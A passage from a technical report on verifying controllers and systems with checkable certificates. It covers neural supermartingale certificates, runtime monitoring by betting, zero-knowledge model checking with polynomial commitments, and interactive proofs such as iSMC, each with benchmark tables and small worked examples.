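The results below come from a machine with a fast graphics processor. Badings and colleagues ran each task ten times, and the times are averages that cover both learning and checking, but not the training of the first policy:

| Task | Dimensions | Highest certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
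| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 min, 5 of 10 runs |

Without the two improvements, the same program reached 99.9% on the linear system in about 12 minutes, but only 80% on the pendulum and on collision avoidance. On the harder layout, it produced no result within half an hour.

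Formulas are much easier to check than neural networks when the system is simple enough. Henzinger and colleagues used linear functions for their one-dimensional random walk and certified six requirements at 99.99%, taking 0.35 to 172 seconds on a laptop. For five requirements, they also had the program design the controller, which took up to 47 seconds. To prove that an inequality holds for every x, their method searches for numbers that let it rewrite the inequality in a form that is clearly true. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1, which a party can check by multiplying out. The method applies only to systems and policies described by polynomials, which usually excludes neural networks.

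For a party that receives a neural certificate, the important figure is how long the last check takes. Badings and colleagues report that a typical task takes 3 to 10 rounds of verification at around 20 seconds each, which is about the total time the two-dimensional tasks took. Verification therefore takes up most of the time, and repeating just the last round saves a party only the earlier rounds and the training. The last round is probably also the longest, because the verifier must check every cell, while a bad V can fail early.

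The prover could attach the final list of cells, so that the party doesn't have to work out where to split them. The party would still have to test every cell, and the list would be far longer than V. The cells are independent, so a party with many processors can test them in parallel. Another drawback is that the trusted base is much larger than that of the verified checker for finite models. The checker for learned controllers has to calculate ranges, averages and Lipschitz constants for neural networks, and here it runs on a numerical library and a graphics processor.

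### The policy's value function as its certificate

The search for V might be unnecessary, because many reinforcement learning programs already estimate a policy's *value function*, which is the expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, a constant minus this value function is a certificate.

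Suppose the cart earns 1 point per step once it reaches the ward, where it stays, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at the ward, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these totals from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the difference falls with every step towards the ward. If the policy sends the cart to the broken lift instead, the cart never earns anything, so the difference stays at 10 and the check fails.

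Abate and colleagues extend this to the same broad class of requirements that the automata above cover, but only when the policy meets the requirement with probability 1. The logistics desk could use it to show that trips end, but the insurer couldn't use it for a crash limit of 0.025. Abate and colleagues also assume that the average time the policy needs to make progress is bounded. The party doesn't have to confirm this, because any function that passes the check is a valid certificate, however it was found.

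They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where a robot moves as intended with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. All eight good policies produced valid certificates, and all eight bad ones failed the check, including one that meets its requirement with probability 0.83. The model checker PRISM confirmed the probabilities.

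In this test, Abate and colleagues calculated the value functions exactly. They leave open whether the method works when a neural network estimates them in a continuous space. The margins can be very small. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.99 and the cart is 500 steps from its goal, the certificate's value is about 99.3 and falls by less than 0.01 on the next step. Network errors slightly larger than that could violate the condition even though the policy is good. The cell-by-cell check would also take as much computation as before, since the value function replaces only the learner's work.

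### When the model is uncertain

Every check so far relies on the model. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, V may rise on average where it was proved to fall. A proof can instead cover a range of models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each unknown quantity, such as the floor's slipperiness, as an extra state variable that never changes. An ordinary certificate for the enlarged system then holds for every value in the range.

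Some values of the unknown quantity may make the requirement impossible to meet. In their running example, the controller can push forward by at most 0.6 per step while an unknown drift lies between −1 and 1, so it can't overcome a strong backward drift. Their program therefore divides the range of values into a part where the requirement provably holds, a part where it provably fails and a small undecided remainder. It also returns a policy as a formula that includes the unknown quantity, so the cart has to know the actual value to follow it. The program handles polynomial systems, and a cell-by-cell check would need another dimension for every unknown quantity.

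### Monitoring the certificate while the system runs

The party can also monitor the real system to test whether V behaves as the certificate requires. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this. Some conditions are easy to monitor. For example, if V must be at least 1 in unsafe states, the party can check its value directly in any unsafe state it observes. The condition on V's average change is harder to monitor, because V can rise by chance in a single step even when the certificate is correct.

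Their monitor gathers evidence by betting against the certificate. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Before each step it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its money by 1 + λ·W. The score W is positive if V rose more than the certificate allows on average, and it is never below −1. If the certificate is right, the average score is at most 0, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05.

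Let V be the monitor's money multiplied by δ. V starts at δ, is never negative, and reaches 1 exactly when the monitor raises an alarm. Its average never rises while the certificate holds. By the safety rule at the start of this section, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 forward or, with probability 1/4, it slips 0.01 back. The certificate is its distance from the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. The real ground has a hill that the model left out, where the robot slips more often. A monitor bets on slips, scoring each step forward −0.25 and each slip 0.75, which averages to 0 on flat ground. If the robot slips half the time on the hill, the average there is 0.25. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the monitor's money by 1.375 and a step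 forward multiplies it by 0.875. Starting from 1, the money would typically reach 20 after about 33 steps at that slip rate.

But the robot needs about 600 steps to reach the hill, and a monitor that kept staking 0.5 would lose nearly all its money on the way. The monitor therefore bases its stake on earlier scores and keeps some money in reserve for fresh bets. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting the earlier scores: equally, by how recent they are, and by how close the robot was to its present position. An alarm doesn't prove that the requirement fails, because a robot that slips half the time on the steepest part would still reach its target, only later than the certificate guaranteed.

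Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitors on systems whose behaviour they had changed, with 50 runs per setting and δ = 0.05:

| Change to the system | Steps that break the condition | Alarms, best monitor | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 50 of 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 50 of 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 6% | 0 of 50 | none |
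| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 34 of 50 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller weakened by 5% | 100% | 19 of 50 | none (under half detected) |
| Linear controller weakened by 20% | 100% | 50 of 50 | 1,349 |

Only the monitor that weights by position raised any alarm in the building and tank tests. It can detect that V behaves badly in one region even if V behaves well on average. The three monitors also ran on 16 learned controllers with the neural certificates of Badings and colleagues, under changed conditions. The monitor that weights by position raised an alarm in 43% of those runs, and the other two in about 11%.

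A party that accepts monitoring instead of a proof gives up the guarantee it cared about. The insurer wanted a limit on the chance of a crash, but the monitor limits only the chance of a false alarm. The cart may crash before there is enough evidence of a violation. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a limit on the detection delay for unbroken violations, but weak violations take very long to detect. With δ = 0.05 and a 95% chance of detection, detection takes up to about 4,800 observations at an average score of 0.1 and up to about 480,000 at 0.01.

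The monitor also checks V only where the system goes. If V is wrong in a part of the building that the cart enters once a year, the monitor can't detect the error until then, whereas the cell-by-cell check would have covered that part before the cart moved. The party has to keep the monitor running for as long as the system runs and trust that the positions and speeds it receives are real.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of parties, and can be as high as 50% if ten parties each monitor their own certificate at δ = 0.05. To keep that chance to at most 5%, each party would have to set δ to 0.005 and wait until its money reaches 200. On the hill, that would take about 57 steps instead of 33.

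In return, the monitor needs no division into cells, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. It can also detect that the model is wrong, which no check inside the model can do. A party can therefore use both, checking the certificate against the model before the system starts and then monitoring the same V to find out whether the real system still behaves as the model predicted.

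## Zero-knowledge model checking: verifying a system that stays secret

Every check so far has needed some access to the system. The insurer worked from its own list of the cart's probabilities, the kernel read each program before running it, and the monitor saw the cart's position at every step. A company that sells controllers or chips may refuse this access because the design is what it sells, but its customers and regulators still want their requirements checked. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) study audits that keep AI-enabled software secret, since regulations such as the EU's now require providers to account for what their systems do.

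An ordinary certificate doesn't resolve this conflict, because a party needs the system to check the certificate, and the certificate itself may reveal secrets. Ke, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *ZK-ProVer* that the usual evidence from program verification can expose details of a defect, including the inputs that trigger it.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, combine such proofs with certificates. Their scheme has five parts:

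- The system M, meaning its start states and possible steps, stays with the provider.
- The requirement φ is public.
- The certificate is public too. It consists of a ranking function and a small automaton.
- A public *commitment* fixes which system the provider means. It works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can see what is inside and the provider can't swap the contents later.
- A public proof shows that the provider knows a system that matches the commitment and for which the certificate is valid.

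The provider calculates the commitment from M and a random number. If it used M alone, a competitor who suspected a particular design could calculate that design's commitment and compare it with the provider's. The scheme is sound in the sense of the first section, except that a cheating provider has a negligible chance of success. It covers only systems without probabilities, so it cannot yet verify the insurer's crash limit.

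### Turning a requirement about time into a count

Berrang and colleagues' running example is the handshake that opens an internet connection. The client sends a request and waits for an answer. If none arrives within a random time, it resends the request and picks a new time from a range twice as long. It gives up after three attempts. One party requires that the client never wait forever.

To prove this, the provider builds an automaton that recognises violations. It starts in state q0, where it allows any step of the client. At any moment it may move to a second state, q1, where it allows only steps from a waiting state, and every step it takes within q1 is *marked*. If the client then stops waiting, the automaton gets stuck. A run of the client therefore violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can move to q1 and take marked steps forever.

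The party now has to know only that the client and the automaton, running together, can't take infinitely many marked steps. The same construction works for every requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for statements with words like "always" and "eventually". (The automata in the previous section marked states that a run had to keep visiting. This automaton marks steps that must stop.)

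The ranking function V gives each pair of a client state and an automaton state a non-negative whole number or infinity. It has to meet three conditions:

1. V is finite for every start state of the system paired with a start state of the automaton.
2. When the system and the automaton take a step together from a pair with a finite value, V doesn't rise.
3. If that step is marked, V falls by at least 1.

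V is then an upper bound on the number of marked steps remaining. Unlike a classical ranking function, V may stay constant during unmarked steps, so it also works for systems that run forever. The pairs with finite values form an inductive invariant, because the run starts in one of them and V can't rise from a finite value to infinity.

A smaller client shows how the check works. It makes at most two attempts. Its first timer starts at 0 or 1 ticks and its second at 0 to 3, and an answer can arrive at any time while it waits:

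| Client state | V with q0 | V with q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (start) | 6 | 0 |
| Waiting, attempt 1, 1 tick left | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting, attempt 1, 0 ticks left | 6 | 5 |
| Waiting, attempt 2, 3 ticks left | 6 | 4 |
| Waiting, attempt 2, 2 ticks left | 6 | 3 |
| Waiting, attempt 2, 1 tick left | 6 | 2 |
| Waiting, attempt 2, 0 ticks left | 6 | 1 |
| Connected | 6 | 0 |
| Given up | 6 | 0 |
| Waiting, attempt 3 | infinity | infinity |

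The client never makes a third attempt, but its counter could hold the number 3, so the table needs a value for that state. The three conditions hold:

- The client starts in Closed and the automaton in q0, where V is 6.
- While the automaton stays in q0, V stays at 6. When it moves to q1, V goes from 6 to at most 6.
- In q1, each tick lowers V by 1. When the first timer runs out, V goes from 5 to at most 4. When the client gives up, V goes from 1 to 0, and when an answer arrives, V drops to 0.

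The client therefore waits for at most six steps. If a faulty client went back to its first attempt instead of giving up, V could go from 1 to 6, which breaks the third condition. No other V would work for that client, because it can wait forever.

### Ruling out the forbidden steps

A party that can't see the client's steps can't test the conditions on them, but it can work out which steps would break a condition, because V and the automaton are public. The provider then proves that the secret system contains none of those steps.

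The small client has 10 states, so there are 100 possible steps, counting steps from a state to itself. V forbids 30 of them. Nine lead into the third attempt from the other states, and 21 lead from a waiting state to the same or another waiting state without lowering V. The only forbidden start state is the third attempt. The party lists the forbidden steps and start state itself, so the provider can't leave any out.

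For the proof, both sides number the possible steps in the same way. The provider then constructs a polynomial p that equals 1 at the number of every real step and 0 at all the others, and commits to it. Suppose there were only three possible steps, that step 2 is real, and that steps 1 and 3 are forbidden. The provider would use

p(x) = −(x − 1)(x − 3),

which is 0 at 1, 1 at 2 and 0 at 3. A polynomial is 0 at both forbidden numbers exactly when (x − 1)(x − 3) divides it without a remainder. Here the quotient is −1, and the provider proves that the system avoids both forbidden steps by committing to the quotient.

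If step 3 were real as well, the polynomial would be p(x) = −½(x − 1)(x − 4), which equals 1 at both 2 and 3. This polynomial is not divisible by (x − 1)(x − 3), so the provider would have no quotient polynomial to commit to.

The party can check the division without seeing the polynomials. In the KZG commitment scheme, a commitment is in effect the polynomial's value at a secret point τ, in encrypted form. The party can use the commitments to test whether p(τ) equals the quotient times the known divisor, both evaluated at τ. If the division leaves a remainder, p and that product are different polynomials, which agree at very few points, and the provider doesn't know whether τ is one of them.

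This protection fails if the provider learns τ. Someone has to generate τ during setup and then destroy it, so a party that didn't take part has to trust whoever did. Several parties can share the job so that τ stays unknown as long as at least one of them destroys its share.

The proof consists of two *group elements*, which are points on an elliptic curve. One covers the start states and the other covers the steps. On a widely used curve they take up 96 bytes together, whether the system has ten states or a thousand. Checking the proof takes more work as the system grows, because the party must list all the forbidden steps, and the number of possible steps is the square of the number of states. The provider's work also grows with the square of the number of states.

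### Proving rules instead of steps

Berrang and colleagues' second algorithm works without listing states. It applies to systems written as *guarded commands*, which are rules such as "if at least one tick is left, subtract one", with linear conditions on whole numbers. For each rule, the provider shows that no values of the variables both satisfy the rule and violate the conditions on V.

Let t be the number of ticks left before a step and t′ the number after it. While the client waits on one attempt, V is t plus a constant, so V fails to fall if t ≤ t′. The rule implies that t′ ≤ t − 1. Adding the two inequalities gives t + t′ ≤ t + t′ − 1, or 0 ≤ −1, so no values satisfy both. With more inequalities, the provider may have to multiply some by positive numbers before adding them, so that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever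 no fractions satisfy all the inequalities.

The provider commits to the rule's secret coefficients and the secret multipliers, and proves that with these numbers the variables cancel, the remaining statement is false, and every multiplier lies between 0 and 2^32. The range proof prevents the provider from using a negative multiplier to make a faulty rule appear correct. For example, suppose a faulty rule adds a tick, so that t + 1 ≤ t′. Subtracting t ≤ t′ gives 1 ≤ 0, which looks like a contradiction, but the subtraction isn't valid because it multiplies an inequality by −1. The range also matters because the cryptography calculates modulo a large prime, where −1 equals the prime minus 1.

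The provider can fail to find a proof for a correct system, because the multipliers must be whole numbers within the range.

A system can require thousands of these small proofs. Berrang and colleagues *fold* them into one by adding them with random weights. If one proof contains an error, the weighted sum is almost certain to contain one too. For two errors a and b and a random weight r, the sum a + r·b is zero for at most one value of r if b is not zero, and r comes from a set of about 2^255 numbers. The provider can't choose errors that cancel, because r is a hash of the commitments it has already made. Each small proof keeps its own range proofs, since a sum could hide an out-of-range number.

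### How long it takes

Berrang and colleagues report that within two hours the explicit algorithm, which lists the steps, handles about 2^12 states, or 4,000. The symbolic one, which uses the rules, handles about 2^21, or 2 million. Their timings for individual tasks come from a version of the program without folding, on a machine with 32 processors:

| Task | States | Explicit: prove / check | Small proofs | Symbolic: prove / check |
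|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake, 2 attempts | 64 | 4 s / 0.6 s | 217 | 5 min / 2 min |
| Handshake, 2 attempts, longer timers | 256 | 11 min / 8 s | 217 | 5 min / 2 min |
| Handshake, 3 attempts | 390 | 89 min / 19 s | 260 | 5 min / 2 min |
| Scheduler, 3 nodes | 80 | 1 min / 7 s | 3,791 | 48 min / 22 min |
| Scheduler, 4 nodes | 320 | over 2 h | 13,746 | over 2 h |
| Network address request | 2 million | too large | 2,847 | 49 min / 19 min |

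The amount of work the symbolic algorithm does depends on the number of rules, automaton steps and pieces in V's definition. The network address task needs 2,847 small proofs whether it has 3,600 states or 2 million, and the proving time rises only from 46 to 49 minutes. The three-node scheduler has just 80 states but needs more small proofs than that. The explicit algorithm is faster below 256 states.

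Secrecy makes checking much slower. A party that could see the steps of a client with 390 states would check them against V in a fraction of a second. When the steps are secret, a party using the explicit algorithm spends 14 seconds listing the forbidden steps and 19 seconds checking the proof. For a system with 3,600 states, listing the forbidden steps takes half an hour.

The proofs can also be much longer than two group elements. To keep all the processors busy, the program behind these timings made a separate proof for each forbidden step, about 14,000 for the client with 390 states. In the symbolic algorithm without folding, every small proof includes ten larger elements, which take 576 bytes each on the curve that Berrang and colleagues used. For the network address task, these elements alone would take up about 16 MB.

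### Secret chips and secret neural networks

Other certificates in this report have zero-knowledge versions too. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022), Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues showed how to prove that no assignment satisfies a formula while keeping the proof secret. They suggested using this to show that secret programs are safe.

Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, found a gap in that plan. If the formula is public, a party can simply run a SAT solver on it. If it is secret, a dishonest prover can add "x is true" and "x is false" to it, making it unsatisfiable whatever the program does. They therefore split the formula into a public requirement and a secret system, and the prover must show that the secret part doesn't contradict itself. The two parts may share only the circuit's inputs and outputs, so the prover can't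 introduce a contradiction into the requirement.

In one application, a vendor proves that a secret chip design calculates the same function as a public reference design. The function is public, but an efficient circuit for it can still be valuable. The buyer learns the number of gates in the design and the size of the proof, but not the circuit.

In *ZSafe*, Liu, Parker and Luo (2026) prove safety requirements for secret hardware. They adapted 69 benchmarks from the 2024 hardware model checking competition, with up to 300,000 gates, and proved 90% of them within an hour.

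*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves the *local robustness* of neural networks, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. The paper's example is a hospital's risk model, where a typo in a patient's symptoms shouldn't change the predicted risk. The hospital can't publish the model because its parameters may reveal patients' data.

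The prover first calculates limits on every layer's output without using zero-knowledge techniques, then proves in zero knowledge only that those limits are correct. Four inequalities are enough to confirm each straight line that bounds a neuron's curved response. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, proving took 5 minutes and checking took 10 seconds. An earlier zero-knowledge system for fairness, a related requirement, could handle only about 100 parameters.

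Each of these proofs covers one input and its surroundings. A certificate for a learned cart controller must hold in every cell of the state space, so a similar approach could require thousands or millions of proofs. Berrang and colleagues expect their method to produce too many small proofs for neural networks unless someone develops specialised techniques.

### One commitment for all parties

If the system is secret, a dishonest provider could prove the first party's requirement about one client and the second party's requirement about another. Both proofs would be correct, but there might be no single client that meets both requirements. When every party holds a copy of the system, the parties can check for this by comparing copies.

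The commitment prevents this if all parties receive the same one. Each party has its own V and its own proof, but every proof is about the committed system. Since the provider can't open the commitment to two different systems, that one system meets all the requirements. In the explicit scheme, the parties only have to compare two group elements to check that they received the same commitment, and the provider could, for example, publish these.

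The parties should insist on identical commitment values. The provider can use a new random number to produce a different commitment to the same system, so different values neither prove fraud nor rule it out.

Some commitments don't allow this comparison. In the protocol of Shen and colleagues, the commitments depend on a key that only the checking party knows, so ten buyers would hold ten sets of commitments that they couldn't compare. KZG commitments don't have this problem, because anyone can check them.

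Even a shared commitment doesn't show that the committed system is the one in use. The three conditions on V restrict only the start states and steps that exist, so a provider could commit to a client with no start states and pass every party's check. The proof would be correct, because a client with no start states never runs and so never waits forever. A party can make this harder by also asking for a proof that Closed is a start state and that the committed client includes a few expected steps.

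To rule out a mismatch between the committed system and the real product, someone has to open the commitment and compare the two. In the sale that Shen and colleagues describe, the buyer does this, because it receives the design in return for payment. A regulator that never receives the system would need an inspector whom both sides trust. Berrang and colleagues leave open how commitments made before or after a proof affect security.

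### What the certificates give away

The proof and the commitment reveal nothing about the system, but the requirement and V are public, and Berrang and colleagues warn that these can expose it. In the extreme case, only one system fits them, so anyone who can check the proof could reconstruct the system. They leave it to the user to choose a safe requirement and certificate, and call how to do this systematically an open problem.

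The small client gives an idea of how the leak grows with the number of parties. This calculation is inferred from the three conditions and isn't in the paper. Before any certificate, an outsider knows only that the client's real steps are among the 100 possible ones. The first party's V rules out 30 of these. Only 19 of the remaining 70 are real, so most of what the client does remains hidden.

A second party might require that a connected client never go back to waiting. The provider can certify this with a V that, once the client has connected, is finite only in the Connected state. This forbids the nine steps from Connected to other states. One of them, the step to a third attempt, was already on the first list, so 62 possible steps remain. If a third party requires that a client never try again after giving up, a similar certificate reduces the number to 54.

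Parties that pool their certificates learn everything the certificates reveal, and each new certificate can only add to this. A provider that judges certificates separately may therefore underestimate how much they reveal together. If the provider sends each certificate only to the party that needs it, the others learn less, as long as the parties don't share their certificates.

Even combined, certificates of this kind can rule steps out but can't show that a step is real, because if V is valid for a system, it is also valid for any system with the same start states and a subset of its steps. An outsider can sometimes use other knowledge to work out that a step is real. After the second certificate, the only step left for a connected client is to stay connected, so anyone who knows that the client can connect and never halts knows that this step is real.

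The provider can reduce the leak by choosing V carefully. The table for the small client shows that the first timer never has more than 1 tick left. To hide this, the provider could add states with 2 and 3 ticks left on the first attempt, give them values 7 and 8 with q1, and raise the values with q0 from 6 to 8. The V in the paper has the same effect because it is finite for timers of up to 255 ticks on every attempt, although the first timer always starts below 64.

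Some leaks are harder to avoid. Any V that proves the client can't wait forever must rule out at least 21 of the 36 possible steps among the client's six real waiting states, because the remaining steps must not form a loop.

The provider could also keep the certificate secret, as Zhong and colleagues do with the limits for each layer and Shen and colleagues with the proof that the circuits agree. The explicit algorithm of Berrang and colleagues doesn't allow this, because the party needs V to list the forbidden steps. Keeping V secret would add to the work of the provider, which would have to prove cryptographically that the list is complete.

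## Interactive checking: questioning the prover instead of reading a proof

A party's computer has to read a written certificate from beginning to end to check it. This was manageable for most of the witness circuits in hardware model checking, but some SAT proofs fill a disk. A party can avoid reading a long proof by asking the prover a series of random questions, chosen so that a false claim almost certainly leads to a wrong answer.

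### Why some certificates are long

Suppose a party asks whether a circuit can reach a bad state within ten steps. A list of ten inputs is enough to prove that it can. A certificate that it can't has to rule out every sequence of inputs, and there are already 2^10 of them if the circuit takes one bit per step. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Questions like this one are among the hardest in NP, so if every "no" to these questions also had a short certificate, in any format, NP would equal coNP.

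Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. Researchers also widely expect NP and coNP to differ.

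If they do, then for some circuits the shortest certificate grows faster than any fixed power of the circuit's size. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, describe the worst-case growth as exponential and note that one common type of SAT proof can reach petabytes for complex problems. Reading one petabyte at 100 megabytes per second would take almost four months.

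### The two-graphs game

An *interactive proof* replaces the written certificate with a conversation. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, introduce the idea with a game about two graphs, G1 and G2. The prover claims that they are really different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. In each round:

1. The party secretly picks G1 or G2 at random.
2. It renames the points at random and sends the result to the prover.
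3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ by more than renaming, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they don't, the shuffled graph contains no information about the party's choice, so any prover guesses right with probability 1/2. After k rounds, the party accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−k, or about one in a million for k = 20.

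The game depends on randomness. If the prover could predict every question, it could write down all the answers in advance, and those answers would be an ordinary certificate.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One such problem is whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state, with no limit on the number of steps. IP is the class of problems for which a fast checker can find the right answer, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning a prover of unlimited computing power. Around 1990, researchers proved that IP = PSPACE. A party can therefore have a claim about such a circuit checked in polynomial time, even if every written proof of the claim is too long to read.

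The theorem had little effect on verification tools for decades. Couillard and colleagues explain that the provers in the theoretical protocols list all possible inputs, which takes too long even for small problems. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the classical construction as too slow for real instances. Couillard and colleagues instead built a prover on *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), a compact way to store a function of true-or-false variables. They tested it on logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists". iSMC extends the method to model checking.

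### The trace

iSMC first solves the problem in the usual way and records a *trace*, which lists the operations it performed and the decisions it based on their results. For example, the counter from the hardware section starts at 0 and either adds 2 or waits, and one party requires that it never show 5. A solver can work backwards from 5 and collect the numbers that lead there:

| Round | Numbers from which the counter can reach 5 | Decision in the trace |
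|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | |
| 1 | 3, 5 | the set has changed, so continue |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | the set has changed, so continue |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | the set has changed, so continue |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | the set is the same, so stop |

The solver then confirms that the final set doesn't contain the start, 0. It stores each set as a BDD over the counter's three latches. The trace contains only the operations and decisions, not the BDDs, which can be very large.

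To check the trace, the party must confirm, without calculating the sets, that the decisions are correct, for example that the last two sets are equal. As with a written certificate, it must also use its own copy of the system and requirement, and confirm that the trace follows the algorithm.

### Testing a decision at a random point

Both sides turn each function into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomials give the same results as the original functions. But the party can also evaluate a polynomial at other numbers, where a false claim is much easier to catch. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. iSMC uses 2^61 − 1, but 101 is easier to follow by hand.

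Suppose that a trace contains the false decision that "x or y" is the same function as "exactly one of x and y". The two functions differ only when x and y are both true. As polynomials, they are

x + y − xy and x + y − 2xy.

The party picks x = 5 and y = 7 at random. The first polynomial is 12 − 35 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101, and the second is 12 − 70 = −58, which is 43. Real functions are too large for the party to calculate these values itself, so it asks the prover for both. An honest answer would reveal the difference, so the dishonest prover says that both are 43.

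The party then asks for the values of x and y that led to the first 43. The true values, 5 and 7, give 78, so the prover has to change at least one of them. For instance, it could answer 5 and 41, because 5 + 41 − 5·41 = −159, which is 43 modulo 101. But the party chose y = 7 itself, so it rejects the claim.

In a longer trace, the party works back through the operations in this way, replacing each claim about a result with claims about its inputs. Eventually only claims about single variables remain, which the party can check because it knows their values. If a claim near the end of the trace is false, at least one of these remaining claims will almost always be false too.

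The two polynomials in the example agree only when x or y is 0, which is about 2% of all points modulo 101. In general, two different polynomials in n variables, with no variable raised to a power above 1, agree on at most n/p of the points modulo a prime p. If two functions of 20 true-or-false variables differ on only one of about a million inputs, a test at one random input has about a one in a million chance of finding the difference. Comparing the corresponding polynomials at a random point modulo p = 2^61 − 1 would miss it with a probability of less than 1 in 10^17.

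### Keeping the powers low

Multiplying polynomials can raise the powers of their variables. "x and x" becomes x², and each further operation can double the power. So iSMC replaces every higher power of x with x, which is allowed because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The party has to check this replacement too.

Czerner and colleagues give an example. A dishonest prover claims that "x and x" is true for two values of x, when it is true only for x = 1. With one variable, the number of solutions is twice the reduced polynomial's value at x = 1/2, so the prover is claiming a value of 1. (Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, since 2·51 = 102.)

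The party asks for the polynomial p(x) before the reduction. Reducing a polynomial in x gives the straight line through p(0) and p(1), so its value at 1/2 is their average. For the true polynomial, x², that average is 1/2, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends something else, such as p(x) = 1, whose average is 1. The party picks a random number r and checks whether p(r) = r². This holds only if r is 1 or 100, so the lie succeeds with probability 2/101. Other false polynomials do no better, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points.

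The order matters here. If the prover had known that r would be 3, it could have sent

p(x) = (x² + 3x)/2.

Then p(0) = 0 and p(1) = 2, so the average is 1, and p(3) = 9 = 3². Both checks pass although the claim is false.

### Requirements and running times

iSMC accepts requirements in *computation tree logic* (CTL), which can describe what remains possible as well as what must happen. An example is "wherever the cart is, it can still get back to the dock". A party can add *justice conditions*, which limit the requirement to runs in which certain things happen again and again. The logistics desk could require that every trip ends as long as the lift keeps coming back into service. The conversation can confirm that a requirement fails as well as that it holds. iSMC doesn't handle probabilities, so it can't check the insurer's crash limit.

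Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on 53 benchmarks from the liveness track of the 2025 hardware competition. These were the benchmarks that iSMC could finish within 15 minutes, out of the track's 264:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | at most 2.54 in 10 million |
| Checking time | at most 3.6 s; on average 33.4 times less than the prover's time |
| Prover's time, including solving | 1 to 2.8 times the solving time; 2 times on average |
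| Solving time compared with NuSMV | 5.84 times as long on average |

NuSMV is an established model checker that also uses BDDs but gives no evidence for its answers. Part of the slowdown occurs because iSMC's solver can't yet use a shortcut that nobody has found a direct way to certify.

The checking time depends on the length of the trace and the number of variables, but not on how long the operations took. An operation on two huge BDDs may take the solver minutes, but it is a single line in the trace. Checking therefore tends to save more time on larger problems. On benchmarks with long traces and small BDDs, checking took almost as long as proving.

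A party could also run NuSMV itself. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a crude estimate that this would take about three times as long as checking. The party would also have to trust NuSMV.

Traces can be exponentially long too. Consider a 30-bit counter that goes up by 1 at each step. A solver working backwards from the highest number would find one new number per round, so the trace would have about a billion rounds. Another method works out which numbers are up to 2 steps apart, then up to 4, 8 and so on, and needs only about 30 rounds. With this method the trace always has polynomial length, so the party can check it in polynomial time, as the theorem guarantees. But Czerner and colleagues note that the method is much less efficient for the solver.

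### A prover that remembers earlier questions

TraceCert, the protocol described above, is safe against any prover, including one that remembers the whole conversation. Czerner and colleagues prove that a false decision in a trace with N operations and n variables passes with probability at most (4nN + n)/p. For 100 variables and a million operations, this bound is about 1.7 in 10 billion.

TraceCert works through the trace from the end, while the solver starts at the beginning, so the prover has to keep every BDD until the questioning is over. In a variant called TraceCertRev, the verifier asks questions in the solver's order, so the prover can delete BDDs it no longer needs. Together with other improvements, this made iSMC 2.26 times as fast on average as a version built on the older protocol and library of Couillard and colleagues, and cut its memory use by a factor of about 16.

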